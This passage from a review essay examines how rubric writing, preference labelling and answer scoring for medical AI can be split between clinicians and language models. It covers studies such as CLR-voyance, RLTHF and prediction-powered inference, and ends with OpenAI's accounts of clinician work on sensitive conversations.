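An expert can guide a model without writing every rule or criterion it follows. Canvas Medical's researchers had either a clinician or a model write each rubric in full, whereas other teams have split the writing between experts and models. Some have a model draft the guidance and experts edit it or vote on it. Others ask people to label only the cases that a model probably got wrong, or to correct a small batch that the model then imitates. All of these arrangements save expert time, but they differ in which mistakes they miss.

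### Editing a model's draft

*CLR-voyance* (Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that advises doctors about hospital patients. The researchers cut each record of a completed hospital stay at a random point. A language model then read the whole record and wrote a question for that point in the stay, a reference answer and a rubric. The model under test saw only the part before the cut.

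The rubric writer therefore knew what the care team did next, which even a specialist at the bedside wouldn't have known. The researchers excluded patients who died or returned to hospital within two years, so the team's actions were a reasonable guide to good care. These draft rubrics should need less editing than most.

Two orthopaedic surgeons reviewed the rubrics for spine cases, and two family doctors reviewed those for patients with obesity. The four physicians completed 230 reviews, covering 101 patients and almost 2,500 criteria. They had to mark each criterion as suitable or unsuitable, and could also reword or move criteria and add new ones. They then graded a model's answer with the edited rubric. In a separate test, they chose the better of two answers without knowing which model had written each one.

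| Physician | Criteria reworded | Criteria added | Median time to choose between two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon 1 | 33 | 30 | 13 seconds |
| Surgeon 2 | 5 | 0 | 19 seconds |
| Family doctor 1 | 0 | 0 | 55 seconds |
| Family doctor 2 | 0 | 0 | 36 seconds |

Surgeon 1 edited the rubric in 44 of 52 cases. Many additions required the model to recommend examining the patient first, or to account for recent surgery, for instance by preventing blood clots. Family doctor 2 reworded none of the 676 criteria, added none, and left one written comment.

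Overall, the physicians reworded 1.5 percent of the criteria and marked 11 percent as unsuitable. If their reviews were thorough, the model did nearly all the writing, and the experts' main task was to read the criteria.

### Good drafts or inattentive approval

Nagar and colleagues attribute the difference to specialty. They think the family doctors treated the rubric as a screening list and saved their judgment for grading the answers, while the surgeons were willing to rewrite criteria they considered clinically wrong. But Surgeon 2 reworded only five criteria and added none, so the main contrast is between one surgeon and the other three physicians. With only four physicians, the study can't separate the effect of specialty from that of personal habit.

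The drafts for the obesity cases may also have been better, or the family doctors may have approved them without much thought. The edited rubrics would look the same either way.

There is some evidence that the family doctors graded the model's answers carefully, though it doesn't show that they read the rubrics carefully. Family doctor 1 wrote most of the study's 387 comments, and many described serious faults in the answers. In 14 cases, the model described a 45-year-old man having a heart attack when the patient was a woman in her seventies. This doctor evidently read the answers closely but did not change the wording of the rubrics. When the two family doctors graded the same answers, their Cohen's kappa was 0.66. It would have been close to zero if Family doctor 2 had ticked boxes at random.

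Other evidence is less convincing. Nagar and colleagues say physicians reordered almost every rubric, and point out that 96 percent of the obesity rubrics began with a criterion about accuracy. An unedited rubric would also begin that way, because the model's drafts cycled through five types of criteria, starting with accuracy.

The number of edits isn't a reliable measure of care either, because someone who edits rubrics thoroughly may skim answers. Surgeon 1, who edited the most, took a median of 13 seconds to choose between two answers, although answers from the CLR-voyance model averaged about 8,300 characters, too many to read in that time. The same answer appeared in three comparisons, so the surgeon may already have read it in some cases. Still, when the two surgeons agreed on a winner, it was the longer answer 99 percent of the time.

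Planted faults would show whether a reviewer is reading the drafts. Before the review, another physician could put a wrong dose into some drafts and remove an essential criterion from others. The share of planted faults that a reviewer catches, d, then shows how much their silence about the rest is worth. If a reviewer finds nothing to reword in n criteria, the true share that needs rewording is, with 95 percent confidence, below about

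3 / (n × d)

For 676 criteria, a reviewer who catches 90 percent of planted faults would put the limit at about 0.5 percent. One who catches 10 percent would put it at 4.4 percent, or about one faulty criterion in every two rubrics of this length. (The formula treats criteria as independent, which those in the same rubric are not, so the real limits would be somewhat higher.)

Researchers should calculate d separately for errors and omissions, because omissions are harder to notice. For a random tenth of cases, reviewers could also list their own criteria before seeing the draft. This would take longer but would show how often the draft influenced what they considered important.

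The physicians kept only 27 of the 71 criteria that deduct points for harmful behaviour (38 percent), compared with 89 percent of all criteria. This supports Gunjal and colleagues' suggestion that models are bad at predicting which mistakes to penalise. A team with little expert time could have specialists write the penalty criteria and leave the rest to a model.

### Voting on a model's draft

*MedDialogRubrics* (Gong, Fang and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company Ant Group, requires less from each expert. The benchmark has 5,200 invented patients and more than 60,000 criteria. It tests whether a model playing the doctor asks the right questions, so each criterion is a piece of information that a competent clinician would ask for.

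The drafting is almost entirely automatic. Software retrieves relevant medical guidelines, and a model proposes several sets of criteria. A second model scores each set for relevance, completeness, repetition and clarity. A separate step checks for unsafe questions and whether the set covers the warning signs in the guidelines. If a set fails, another model revises it and the process repeats.

Three experts then vote independently to keep or delete each criterion, and can suggest changes to its wording. A criterion stays if at least two vote to keep it. Afterwards, the system merges overlapping criteria and rewords the rest using the experts' comments.

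Voting on criteria is much cheaper than writing them. Three votes on each of 60,000 criteria make 180,000 votes, not counting votes on criteria that the experts deleted or the system merged. At ten seconds per vote and $100 an hour, this would take 500 hours and cost $50,000, excluding the time experts need to read the cases. Writing 60,000 criteria would cost about $670,000 at Canvas Medical's cost per rubric.

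The vote can remove a bad criterion, but only if two of the three experts notice the problem. Suppose each of them independently votes to delete a bad criterion with probability p. The panel then deletes it with probability

3p² − 2p³

If each reviewer has an 80 percent chance of catching a bad criterion, a majority vote of three removes 90 percent of them, more than one expert would alone. If each has only a 30 percent chance, the vote removes 22 percent, fewer than one expert would. Majority voting therefore improves the results of attentive reviewers but worsens those of inattentive ones. It can also overrule the one person who knows the subject. If a cardiologist sees that a question is misleading but two colleagues from other fields don't, the question stays.

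The value of p doesn't matter when a criterion is missing, because the experts have nothing to vote on. In the acetaminophen example, three pharmacists could approve the liver warning and the advice to see a doctor without being asked whether the rubric should include a daily maximum. An expert might mention the gap in a comment, but the comments are for revising existing criteria. The automatic check for warning signs helps only if the retrieved guidelines cover what is missing.

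Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, covering about 52 percent of the key questions, and Gong and colleagues conclude that even advanced models miss nearly half of what experts consider critical. But a model gets no credit for asking a good question that the drafts omitted. To estimate how often this happens, the experts could write their own questions for about a hundred cases before voting.

### Labelling only the likely mistakes

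Another way to save effort is to send people only the items where they are likely to disagree with a model. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) applies this to labels marking which of two answers is better. The researchers, mostly at Microsoft, designed the method for companies that want to customise a model with confidential data that only their own specialists may read.

It works as follows:

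1. A general-purpose model, such as GPT-4o, reads a description of the task and labels the better answer in every pair.
2. The researchers train a reward model on those labels. It learns the patterns that most of them share.
3. The reward model scores both answers in each pair. The score of the answer that GPT-4o preferred, minus the score of the other, is the margin.
4. The researchers sort the pairs by margin. A large positive margin means that the label fits the general pattern and is probably right. A margin near or below zero means that the label is doubtful.
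5. They reverse the labels with the most negative margins automatically. People label the next most doubtful group.
6. A new reward model trains on the human labels and the AI labels that seem safe, and the process repeats from step 3.

For example, suppose GPT-4o prefers the first answer in each of three pairs. If the reward model scores the answers in the first pair 2.1 and −0.4, the margin is 2.5 and the method keeps GPT-4o's label. In the second pair, scores of −0.2 and 0.3 give a margin of −0.5, so a person chooses the label. In the third, scores of −1.5 and 1.2 give a margin of −2.7, so the method reverses the label without human review.

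Xu and colleagues tested this on two public datasets, one of helpful and harmless answers and one of Reddit post summaries. Accuracy is the share of new pairs on which the reward model's choice matches the reference label.

| Dataset | Share of human labels used | Accuracy with GPT-4o's labels only | Accuracy with selected human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and harmless answers | 6% | 74.7% | 89.6% |
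| Reddit summaries | 7% | 78.8% | 88.0% |

On the first dataset, 6 percent is about 9,700 of 161,000 labels. At five minutes each, that is roughly 800 hours of work instead of 13,400. Labeling the same number of randomly chosen pairs, rather than selected ones, produced only about a sixteenth of the improvement on the first dataset and a fifth on the second.

The human labels also needed extra weight. In a version that started from GPT-4o mini's labels, accuracy on the first dataset rose from 75.0 to 87.7 percent over five rounds. It reached only 75.8 percent when the researchers neither repeated each human label four times nor left out doubtful AI labels. A few thousand corrections can evidently have little effect when many more mistakes remain uncorrected.

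Models trained on the resulting labels did slightly better than models trained on all the human labels. On the first dataset, Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked their answers over those of a reference model 58.1 percent of the time, compared with 55.7 percent for full human labelling.

But the experiment required far more than 6 percent of the human labels, all of which came from existing datasets. Xu and colleagues considered many of those labels wrong, so they first trained a reward model on all of them and reversed the ones it disagreed with, which were 25 percent of the first dataset and 20 percent of the second. They then treated the corrected labels as the truth throughout. This is partly justified, since models trained on the corrected labels gave better answers. But a company starting with no labels couldn't clean its data this way. Labels that already fit one reward model are also easier for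 another to learn, which probably makes the method look more efficient than it would be in practice.

No specialists took part, and neither dataset requires much specialist knowledge. The method is good at finding labels that are inconsistent with the rest, so the biggest risk for expert work is a mistake that the first model makes consistently, which can happen when it lacks knowledge. If GPT-4o always preferred answers with the standard adult dose of acetaminophen, whatever the patient's weight, the reward model would learn that preference. The wrong labels would get large positive margins, so no pharmacist would check them.

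RLTHF includes a check on the labels it treats as most reliable, but people review fewer than one in a thousand pairs for it, or at most about 160 pairs on the larger dataset. If 1 percent of the pairs involved drug doses, the sample would contain one or two. For specialised work, it would be safer to have experts check a larger random sample within each high-risk topic, even where the model seems confident.

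### Correcting a small batch and scaling it up

Experts can also focus on examples for a model to imitate. SPRI used its seed examples this way, but nobody corrected the rubrics it then generated. *ProMedical* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds rounds of correction. The researchers, at the Chinese company Xunfei Healthcare Technology, wanted a rubric for each of about 52,000 medical questions.

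Experts first wrote general instructions, and Gemini 3 Pro used them to write rubrics. In each round, medical professionals corrected a batch of 500 rubrics, fixing false statements and adding missing criteria, which they could not have done by voting. The corrected rubrics became examples in the prompt for the next round. Each batch was about 1 percent of the dataset, so even ten rounds would have covered less than a tenth of it, but the model may apply what it learned from the corrections to questions that no expert has read.

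In one case, an expert corrected a generated rubric for a question from someone whose 83-year-old aunt had just been diagnosed with liver cancer. The question began "If you are a doctor, please answer". One answer explained that it came from an AI, not a doctor, and then gave sympathetic, detailed advice about the first oncology appointment. Under the rubric, this answer failed outright because it didn't play a doctor. The expert objected that the disclaimer was a safety requirement. The revised rubric requires a professional tone but treats pretending to be a doctor as a safety violation. The original criterion would have trained models to pretend to be doctors, and similar criteria could have appeared wherever a user addressed the model as a doctor.

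Geng and colleagues report that 96.4 percent of the generated guidance passed expert review. If that rate applied to whole rubrics across the dataset, about 1,900 would be faulty. The pass rate also depends on how well the reviewers noticed omissions.

A comparison with other methods gives modest evidence that physicians' corrections help. The researchers relabeled an existing medical dataset using three ways of writing rubrics, then trained a reward model on each set of labels. In the most detailed setting, ProMedical's reward model reached 83.6 percent accuracy, compared with 81.3 percent for the method from *Rubrics as Rewards*. But ProMedical's output was about five times as long, so the physicians' corrections may not explain the difference. Examples from experts don't always help either. When Nagar and colleagues showed LLM judges five examples of physicians' verdicts, the judges' accuracy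 changed by about a point at most.

ProMedical also reports physicians' pay, although for judging answers, not correcting rubrics. Ten licensed physicians with at least five years of experience checked pairs of answers against the rubrics for a 795-question benchmark. Each case took about 30 minutes and paid $4, or $8 an hour. Geng and colleagues call this competitive and well above the market rate for text annotation. The hourly rate is close to the one implied by ClinConsensus's estimates, but far below what platforms advertise for medical work.

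If two physicians judged every case, the benchmark took about 800 hours of their time and cost roughly $6,400. At $100 an hour, the same work would have cost $80,000. A project that spent little on experts may therefore still have used a lot of their time.

Paying per case can also encourage inattentive approval. A physician who spends the full half hour earns $8 an hour, while one who agrees with the rubric after five minutes earns $48. The physicians agreed closely with each other (weighted kappa 0.88), so there is no sign that they answered at random. But two physicians who simply accepted whatever the rubric seemed to favour would also agree, so high agreement doesn't rule out inattentive approval.

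### Experts change their criteria as they read

Even an attentive expert may not know everything a rubric needs before seeing any answers. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues studied this in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) with EvalGen, a tool that helps people build automated checks for a model's answers. EvalGen suggests criteria and writes several possible checks for each, either as code or as instructions to an LLM judge. The user grades a sample of answers, and the tool selects the checks that best match those grades.

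The researchers found that people need criteria to grade answers, but that grading also helps them work out their criteria. They call this criteria drift. Some criteria seemed to depend on the particular answers a person had seen, so nobody could have written them all in advance.

A pharmacist writing the acetaminophen rubric might require the correct number of milligrams per dose. An answer might then give the right number but tell the user to take "two tablets", without mentioning that tablets come in different strengths. After seeing that answer, the pharmacist adds a criterion about tablet strength, which was always important but hadn't come to mind before.

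Something similar may have happened in CLR-voyance. The interface hid the model's answer while physicians edited the rubric, so that it wouldn't influence them, but they could change the rubric after reading the answer. Of the 30 criteria that Surgeon 1 added, the model's answer met 25. Nagar and colleagues take this as evidence that the drafts had left out things the model already did well. The surgeon may also have noticed some of those things only because the answer included them.

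A rubric that experts write after seeing one model's answers may favour that model or focus on its particular mistakes. Showing them answers from several models, as PanCanBench did with its doctors, reduces the problem. RubricBench's annotators saw no answers, so their rubrics may have lacked criteria that only an answer would have suggested.

Shankar and colleagues conclude that criteria drift raises serious questions about any method that assumes people can set their standards without seeing a model's output. This concern applies to rubrics written by experts as well as generated ones, so even a careful reviewer will miss some problems in a draft rubric if they review it without seeing outputs.

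A practical compromise is to have experts read a few varied answers, revise the draft rubric, and then freeze it before the main test. If they change it later, every earlier answer must be rescored to keep the results comparable. An LLM judge makes rescoring cheap, but experts also have to come back when new models start making different mistakes, which costs more. The savings from a single round of drafting and checking therefore probably overstate what a developer would save over several years.

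## Theory: how many expert judgments a machine judge can save

Experts also have to score answers when a developer wants to know how good a model is. An LLM judge can score every answer cheaply, but its average score may be wrong. Statisticians have worked out how to correct that average with a few expert scores, and how many expert scores the judge can save.

### Correcting the judge's average

Suppose a hospital wants to know what share of its chatbot's answers its physicians would approve. An LLM judge grades 10,000 answers and approves 82 percent. Physicians grade another 200, chosen at random, and approve 74 percent. The judge approves 84 percent of the same 200, so it seems to be about 10 points too lenient. Subtracting 10 from 82 gives an estimate of 72 percent.

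This is a simple case of prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed for scientists who have many machine predictions and few reliable measurements. If M is the average machine score on the large set, and m and E are the average machine and expert scores on the small one, the estimate is

M + (E − m)

Survey statisticians had long used the same formula under the name "difference estimator".

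The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average if the hospital repeated the exercise many times. Both sets are random samples of the same kind of answer, so M and m have the same expected value and cancel out on average. That leaves the expected value of E, which is the true pass rate. This works for any judge, even one that marks at random, as long as the physicians' sample is random and the judge has not learned from their marks on it. If the physicians picked the most worrying answers, the correction would be wrong.

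*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that, without a correction, a judge can even reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and its answers serve as the answer key. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, while model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. Model A matches the key on 95 questions because it shares 15 of the judge's 20 mistakes. Model B is more accurate but matches the key on only 85 questions, because it shares just 5 of those mistakes.

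### The saving depends on the correlation

A small sample gives only a rough estimate of the judge's bias, so the correction adds random error. If expert and machine scores vary equally, the plain formula reduces variance only when their correlation is above 0.5. At a correlation of 0.3, the corrected estimate has 40 percent more variance than the experts' average alone.

*PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the machine scores a weight, w:

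E + w(M − m)

With w = 0, the estimate does not use the judge, and with w = 1 it is the original formula. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed w, because M − m is zero on average.

The best weight gives the largest saving. Let V be the variance of individual expert scores, U the variance of individual machine scores and C the covariance between the two. With unlimited machine scores, M has no random error, so the variance of the estimate from n expert scores is

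(V − 2wC + w²U) / n

This is smallest when w = C/U, which gives (V − C²/U) / n. The squared correlation ρ² is C²/(UV), so the smallest variance is

V(1 − ρ²) / n

Expert scores alone would give V/n. With the judge's help, n expert scores are therefore worth n / (1 − ρ²).

| Correlation between machine and expert scores | Value of 100 expert scores | Share of expert scores saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 110 | 9% |
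| 0.5 | 133 | 25% |
| 0.7 | 196 | 49% |
| 0.9 | 526 | 81% |
| 0.95 | 1,026 | 90% |

The saving is small unless the correlation is high. In the SPRI experiment, GPT-4o-mini's scores had a correlation with human scores of 0.55 under the benchmark's own rubrics and 0.47 under SPRI's. With the machine scores added, 100 human scores would be worth about 143 in the first case and 129 in the second. Both correlations pool answers from four models, and the correlation within one model's answers may well be lower.

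If machine and expert scores have a correlation of 0.7, 100 expert scores combined with 1,000 machine scores give as precise an estimate as 180 expert scores alone. Adding more machine scores can't raise that number above 196. For yes-or-no marks, no other unbiased method can do better with the same information. For graded scores, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) find in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that a more flexible way of converting machine scores into expected expert scores can save more expert judgments.

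Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, use the formula to derive a planning rule that a judge with correlation ρ reduces the number of expert scores needed by a share of about ρ². For example, estimating a pass rate of around 80 percent to within 4 points, with 95 percent confidence, takes about 384 expert scores without a judge and 196 with a judge whose correlation is 0.7. At five minutes per score and $100 an hour, the cost falls from $3,200 to about $1,630. The number of scores needed doesn't depend on whether the chatbot gives ten thousand answers or a million. The cost grows mainly when a developer wants separate estimates for many models or topics.

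When two versions of a model are compared on the same questions, the relevant correlation is between the judge's and the experts' score differences between the versions. A judge may correlate well with experts on each version because it is good at telling easy questions from hard ones, yet be bad at telling which version answered a question better.

### Disagreement between experts

Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, had already derived much of this, and also considered disagreement among the human raters. If two people often mark the same answer differently, even a machine that perfectly predicted the average person's opinion couldn't predict an individual mark. When r is the correlation between two raters' marks, their result implies that one human mark can never be worth more than

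1 / (1 − r)

At r = 0.5, even a perfect judge can only halve the number of expert marks needed. For yes-or-no marks, Cohen's kappa is close to r if both raters pass a similar share. The two PanCanBench fellows had a kappa of 0.52, so for single marks like theirs, a perfect judge would reduce the number needed by a factor of about 2.1 at most. Averaging marks from several experts, or across a whole rubric's criteria, would reduce the noise and raise this limit.

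Chaganty and colleagues tested their method on summaries and answers to questions, using older metrics, some of which count the words an answer shares with a reference text. The method saved only 7 to 13 percent of the cost. They also found that asking people to correct a summary instead of rating it reduced the variation between raters threefold. Giving experts a clearer task may therefore save as much work as improving the judge.

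### A judge no more accurate than the model

Developers most need to evaluate their newest models, which may be better than any available judge. In a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICLR 2025, Dorner and colleagues proved that when a model is better than its judge, the judge can at best halve the number of expert scores needed.

The theorem covers yes-or-no marks. Let b be the share of the model's answers that experts would pass, and let the agreement rate be how often the judge gives the same mark as the experts. If the agreement rate is at least one half but no higher than b, then ρ² is at most one half. On yes-or-no questions where the judge's own answers serve as the key, the agreement rate is the judge's accuracy, so the condition means the judge is no more accurate than the model.

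The theorem also assumes that experts mark a random sample and that the method treats the judge as a black box, without using a question's content to predict where the judge will be wrong. Under these conditions, Dorner and colleagues showed that no unbiased method has lower variance than the weighted formula.

An example shows why a judge with a high agreement rate can save so few expert judgments. A model gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right. Three judges each give the right verdict on 900 of the answers and the wrong verdict on 100.

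| Judge's 100 mistakes | ρ² | Value of 100 expert scores |
|---|---|---|
| Fails 100 right answers | 0.44 | 180 |
| Fails 90 right answers and passes 10 wrong ones | 0.39 | 164 |
| Passes all 100 wrong answers | 0 | 100 |

The last judge passes every answer, so it agrees with the experts 90 percent of the time but gives no information about which answers are wrong. Even the best of the three fails as many right answers as wrong ones. When a model makes few mistakes, a judge that makes just as many can't separate them from the right answers.

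The proof for this kind of judge can be sketched in three steps:

1. Replace each machine mark with r, the share of answers with that mark that experts would pass. For the first judge in the table, r is 1 for a pass and 0.5 for a fail. This replacement can't lower the squared correlation.
2. The average squared difference between r and the expert's mark is r(1 − r). Someone who guessed "pass" with probability r would disagree with the expert with probability 2r(1 − r), which is twice as large. If D is the average probability of disagreement, the squared error is therefore D/2. Dividing this by the variance of the expert marks, b(1 − b), gives the share of variance that the judge leaves unexplained: 1 − ρ² = D / (2b(1 − b)).
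3. If the judge agrees with the experts no more often than the model is right, D is at least 1 − b. Substituting this gives 1 − ρ² ≥ 1/(2b), so each expert score is worth at most 2b scores.

Since b can't exceed 1, the limit is at most 2. For a model that is right 90 percent of the time, it is 1.8, as in the first row of the table. The limit is much lower if the model correctly answers every question the judge does, plus others. In that case, 100 expert scores on yes-or-no questions are worth at most 112.5, and only 101 for model A in the ranking example.

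Dorner and colleagues also measured the correlations on two benchmarks, MMLU (multiple-choice questions) and MT-Bench (comparisons of chat answers). With yes-or-no marks, the value of an expert score more than doubled only when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 (7B) on MMLU. In many other cases, it fell well short of doubling. The theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the model it judges, and both are far stronger today.

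### When the limit does not apply

The limit rises if the judge is more accurate than the model. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model can make each expert score worth up to four, and a judge that makes a tenth as many can make it worth up to 20. A judge can be more accurate than even the newest models when checking an answer is easier than writing it. A good rubric can make checking easier by supplying knowledge that the judge lacks, so expert time spent writing rubrics may reduce the time needed for marking.

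The theorem also doesn't cover benchmarks on which the model does badly, because the judge's agreement rate is then likely to be higher than the model's score. If a model is right half the time and the judge correctly marks 90 percent of the right answers and 90 percent of the wrong ones, 100 expert scores plus the judge's are worth 278 expert scores alone. With the same judge, they are worth only 164 when the model is right 90 percent of the time. A judge of constant quality therefore saves less expert work as models improve on a fixed benchmark.

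Experts could also mark a separate random sample from each topic instead of one sample from all answers, since a judge that is weaker than the model overall may be stronger on some topics. This seldom helped much in Dorner and colleagues' tests. Even when a stronger model, Claude, judged GPT-4 on MMLU's 57 subjects, the value of an expert score more than doubled in only six. The theorem also doesn't cover sending experts the answers a machine is least sure about, as RLTHF does for training labels, but the estimate then has to account for the uneven sampling.

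A more promising way around the limit is to reuse expert scores from earlier models. The theorem assumes that a developer knows nothing in advance about the judge's bias on a new model, because that bias can differ greatly from one model to the next. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tests whether a correction learned on one system still works on another. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's rates of correct and false passes into the estimate. If a developer has reliable bounds on those rates from earlier work, the new model may need fewer expert scores. But if the new model makes a kind of mistake that is new to the judge, the estimate could be wrong without any warning.

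### Small samples and panels of judges

The claim in *PPI++* that the weighted method never does worse than expert scores alone holds only when there are plenty of expert scores. With few of them, the estimate of the best weight is itself unreliable. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, calculated how good the judge must be for the method to help. For scores that follow a bell curve, the correlation must be above

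1 / √(n − 2)

The required correlation is 0.24 for 20 expert scores and 0.10 for 100, which many judges should reach. A bigger danger is that using the same scores to set the weight and to calculate the margin of error tends to make that margin too narrow. Mani and colleagues avoid this by splitting the expert scores in half and using each half to set the weight for the other. With 20 scores, this raises the required correlation to 0.35. A hospital with only 20 expert scores on drug doses might do better to ignore the judge.

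Adding more judges may not help much, because different models make many of the same mistakes. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) compared 32 models with human labels on three tasks about whether one statement follows from or explains another. They measured how well the panel reproduced the share of people who chose each label for an item. By this measure, the 32 models were worth between 2.3 and 3.8 randomly chosen people, and Li and colleagues estimate that an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth no more than 4.0. This is consistent with the factor-of-two theorem, which is about estimating one model's average score. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) points out that a larger panel also needs more expert labels for calibration.

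### Rubrics, training and experts' mistakes

These results are about measuring a model and don't show whether a machine can write good guidance. But the same formula could reduce the number of expert rubrics a benchmark needs. Experts would write rubrics for a random sample of questions, and a model would write rubrics for all of them. The formula would use an answer's score under the expert rubric as the expert score and its score under the generated rubric as the machine score. On PanCanBench, where generated rubrics raised scores by 17.9 points on average, the correction would remove that inflation from each model's estimated average.

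The saving would probably be modest. RubricRAG's best generated rubrics had a correlation of 0.545 with physicians' rubrics. At that level, 100 expert rubrics would be as useful as about 142, which saves roughly $2,400 at Canvas Medical's cost of $56 per rubric. The developer still wouldn't know which of the generated rubrics were bad.

The correction doesn't help when training with GRPO, because subtracting 10 points from every reward leaves every advantage the same. Training also changes the model's answers, so a bias that experts measured beforehand may soon be out of date.

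Finally, the formulas assume that expert scores are correct. If the physicians' rubric lacks an essential criterion, they may pass answers that should fail, which will bias the estimated pass rate upward no matter how many answers they mark.

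## What AI developers report doing

The companies behind widely used models already divide this work between experts and machines, and several have published accounts of how. OpenAI has written more than the others about its doctors and psychologists, two Chinese developers have described the criteria they use in training, and Anthropic has published the constitution it uses to train its model. Although each company chooses what to disclose, these accounts describe products with very large numbers of users, whereas most of the training experiments used small models.

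### Rules instead of repeated labelling

In July 2024, OpenAI described rule-based rewards, which it had used since GPT-4 and had developed in response to problems with human labels. Labellers ranking replies about self-harm had favoured ones that gave a US suicide hotline number, which did not help people in other countries. Correcting such a preference meant collecting new labels, which was slow and expensive.

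Under the new method, researchers wrote short statements that a model could check, for example that a refusal contains a brief apology or that it judges the user. An LLM judge marked each answer against the statements. A simple formula turned the marks into a number, which OpenAI added to the usual reward for helpfulness. OpenAI could now change the model's behaviour by editing a rule. People labelled only about 500 answers, to tune the judge's prompts. On a measure that combines handling unsafe requests properly with not refusing harmless ones, the model trained this way scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for one trained on human feedback.

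The rules mostly covered the form and tone of a reply. OpenAI could use them to check whether a reply to someone in distress acknowledged the person's feelings, but not whether the model had recognised a delusion. The company warned that the method suits tasks with clear rules better than subjective ones such as essay writing.

### What 170 clinicians wrote and rated

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). A month earlier, the company had planned to consult more than 90 physicians, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). By the end of October, OpenAI said more than 170 clinicians were involved.

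OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the company builds detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to the signs of a sensitive conversation and to good and bad replies. Outside experts review its definitions and policies. The 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners each did at least one of four tasks: writing ideal replies, analysing the model's replies, rating their safety, or giving general advice. OpenAI doesn't say how many did each task, so the 170 may include both clinicians who commented once on the approach and clinicians who wrote ideal replies for weeks.

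OpenAI measured the result in three ways. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared the new model with the older GPT-4o. An automated test compared it with the August version of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area. OpenAI also estimated how often replies in recent real conversations fell short of its guides, and compared that rate with the August version's.

| Area | Fall in undesired replies, rated by clinicians | Replies that passed the automated test, before and after | Estimated fall in failures in real use |
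|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 39% | 27% to 92% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% | 77% to 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 42% | 50% to 97% | About 80% |

The clinicians saw the largest improvement on self-harm, where the automated test showed the smallest. Failures on that test fell by about 61 percent for self-harm, 89 percent for psychosis and mania, and 94 percent for emotional reliance. These results are compatible, because the two comparisons used different older models and may have used different conversations. But OpenAI doesn't report how often the automated test agrees with clinicians on the same replies, so it is hard to know how much to trust a score of 92 percent. The clinicians had already rated 1,814 replies across the three areas, and running the automated test on those replies would measure the agreement at almost no cost.

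Clinicians agreed with each other on whether a reply was desirable 71 to 77 percent of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, and how much depends on the share of replies that were bad. If half were bad, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, would be between about 0.42 and 0.54. If a fifth were bad, two clinicians marking replies at random in that proportion would agree 68 percent of the time, and kappa would be between about 0.09 and 0.28. OpenAI doesn't give the share, but it chose the conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, so the higher range is more plausible.

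Clinicians could not do this work on live conversations, because there are too many of them. OpenAI estimates that 0.15 percent of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026. At the same rate, over 1.3 million people a week would have such conversations, or about 8,000 for each of the 170 clinicians.

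### Notes that a model writes about one person

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) announced a feature in which a model trained for safety reasoning writes guidance for a single case. The model writes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier warning signs, and ChatGPT takes them into account when it replies. For example, if a person mentions suicidal thoughts in one conversation and later asks an ordinary-looking question about medicines in another, a summary of the first conversation can inform ChatGPT's answer.

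Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when the model should write a note, how much of the earlier conversation matters and how long ChatGPT should consider it. The experts helped set the general policy, and a model supplied the details of each case. Writing a note is easier for a model than writing a medical rubric, because the facts the note needs are already in the conversation.

In OpenAI's tests across several conversations, safe replies with GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39 percent for suicide and self-harm and 52 percent for harm to others. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. OpenAI doesn't say whether clinicians or a model gave these scores. The lower accuracy score matters because a false note could make ChatGPT treat a harmless question as a sign of danger.

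### Physician feedback behind ChatGPT Health

OpenAI's physicians have done far more work on general health questions. *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (January 2026) reports that more than 260 physicians had given feedback on model outputs over 600,000 times in two years, across 30 areas, or about 2,300 times each. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that they had reviewed more than 700,000 responses by June. The pace was roughly 820 a day in the first two years and 620 a day afterwards, but both totals are rounded, so the slowdown may not be real. Physicians have kept reviewing responses even though models can now score them.

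OpenAI has physicians judge whether a response is accurate, clear and suitably cautious, and asks them to describe ideal behaviour and point out what is missing. The company says their feedback then "becomes rubrics and evaluation criteria", but doesn't say who converts it. If physicians do, this is conventional expert writing, but if a model does, the method is closer to ProMedical's, in which a model extends experts' corrections to new questions.

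OpenAI also compared its models with physicians, who answered representative health questions with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. In an evaluation of 3,500 responses, a separate panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers higher than the physicians' on accuracy, completeness, communication and other qualities. The model also missed fewer warning signs and asked for missing context more reliably.

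This fits ClinConsensus, where physicians' answers met only a third of the criteria other physicians had written. But writing better answers than physicians doesn't mean the model could have written the panel's criteria. OpenAI doesn't say whether the panel knew which answers came from a model, or whether the model's answers were longer.

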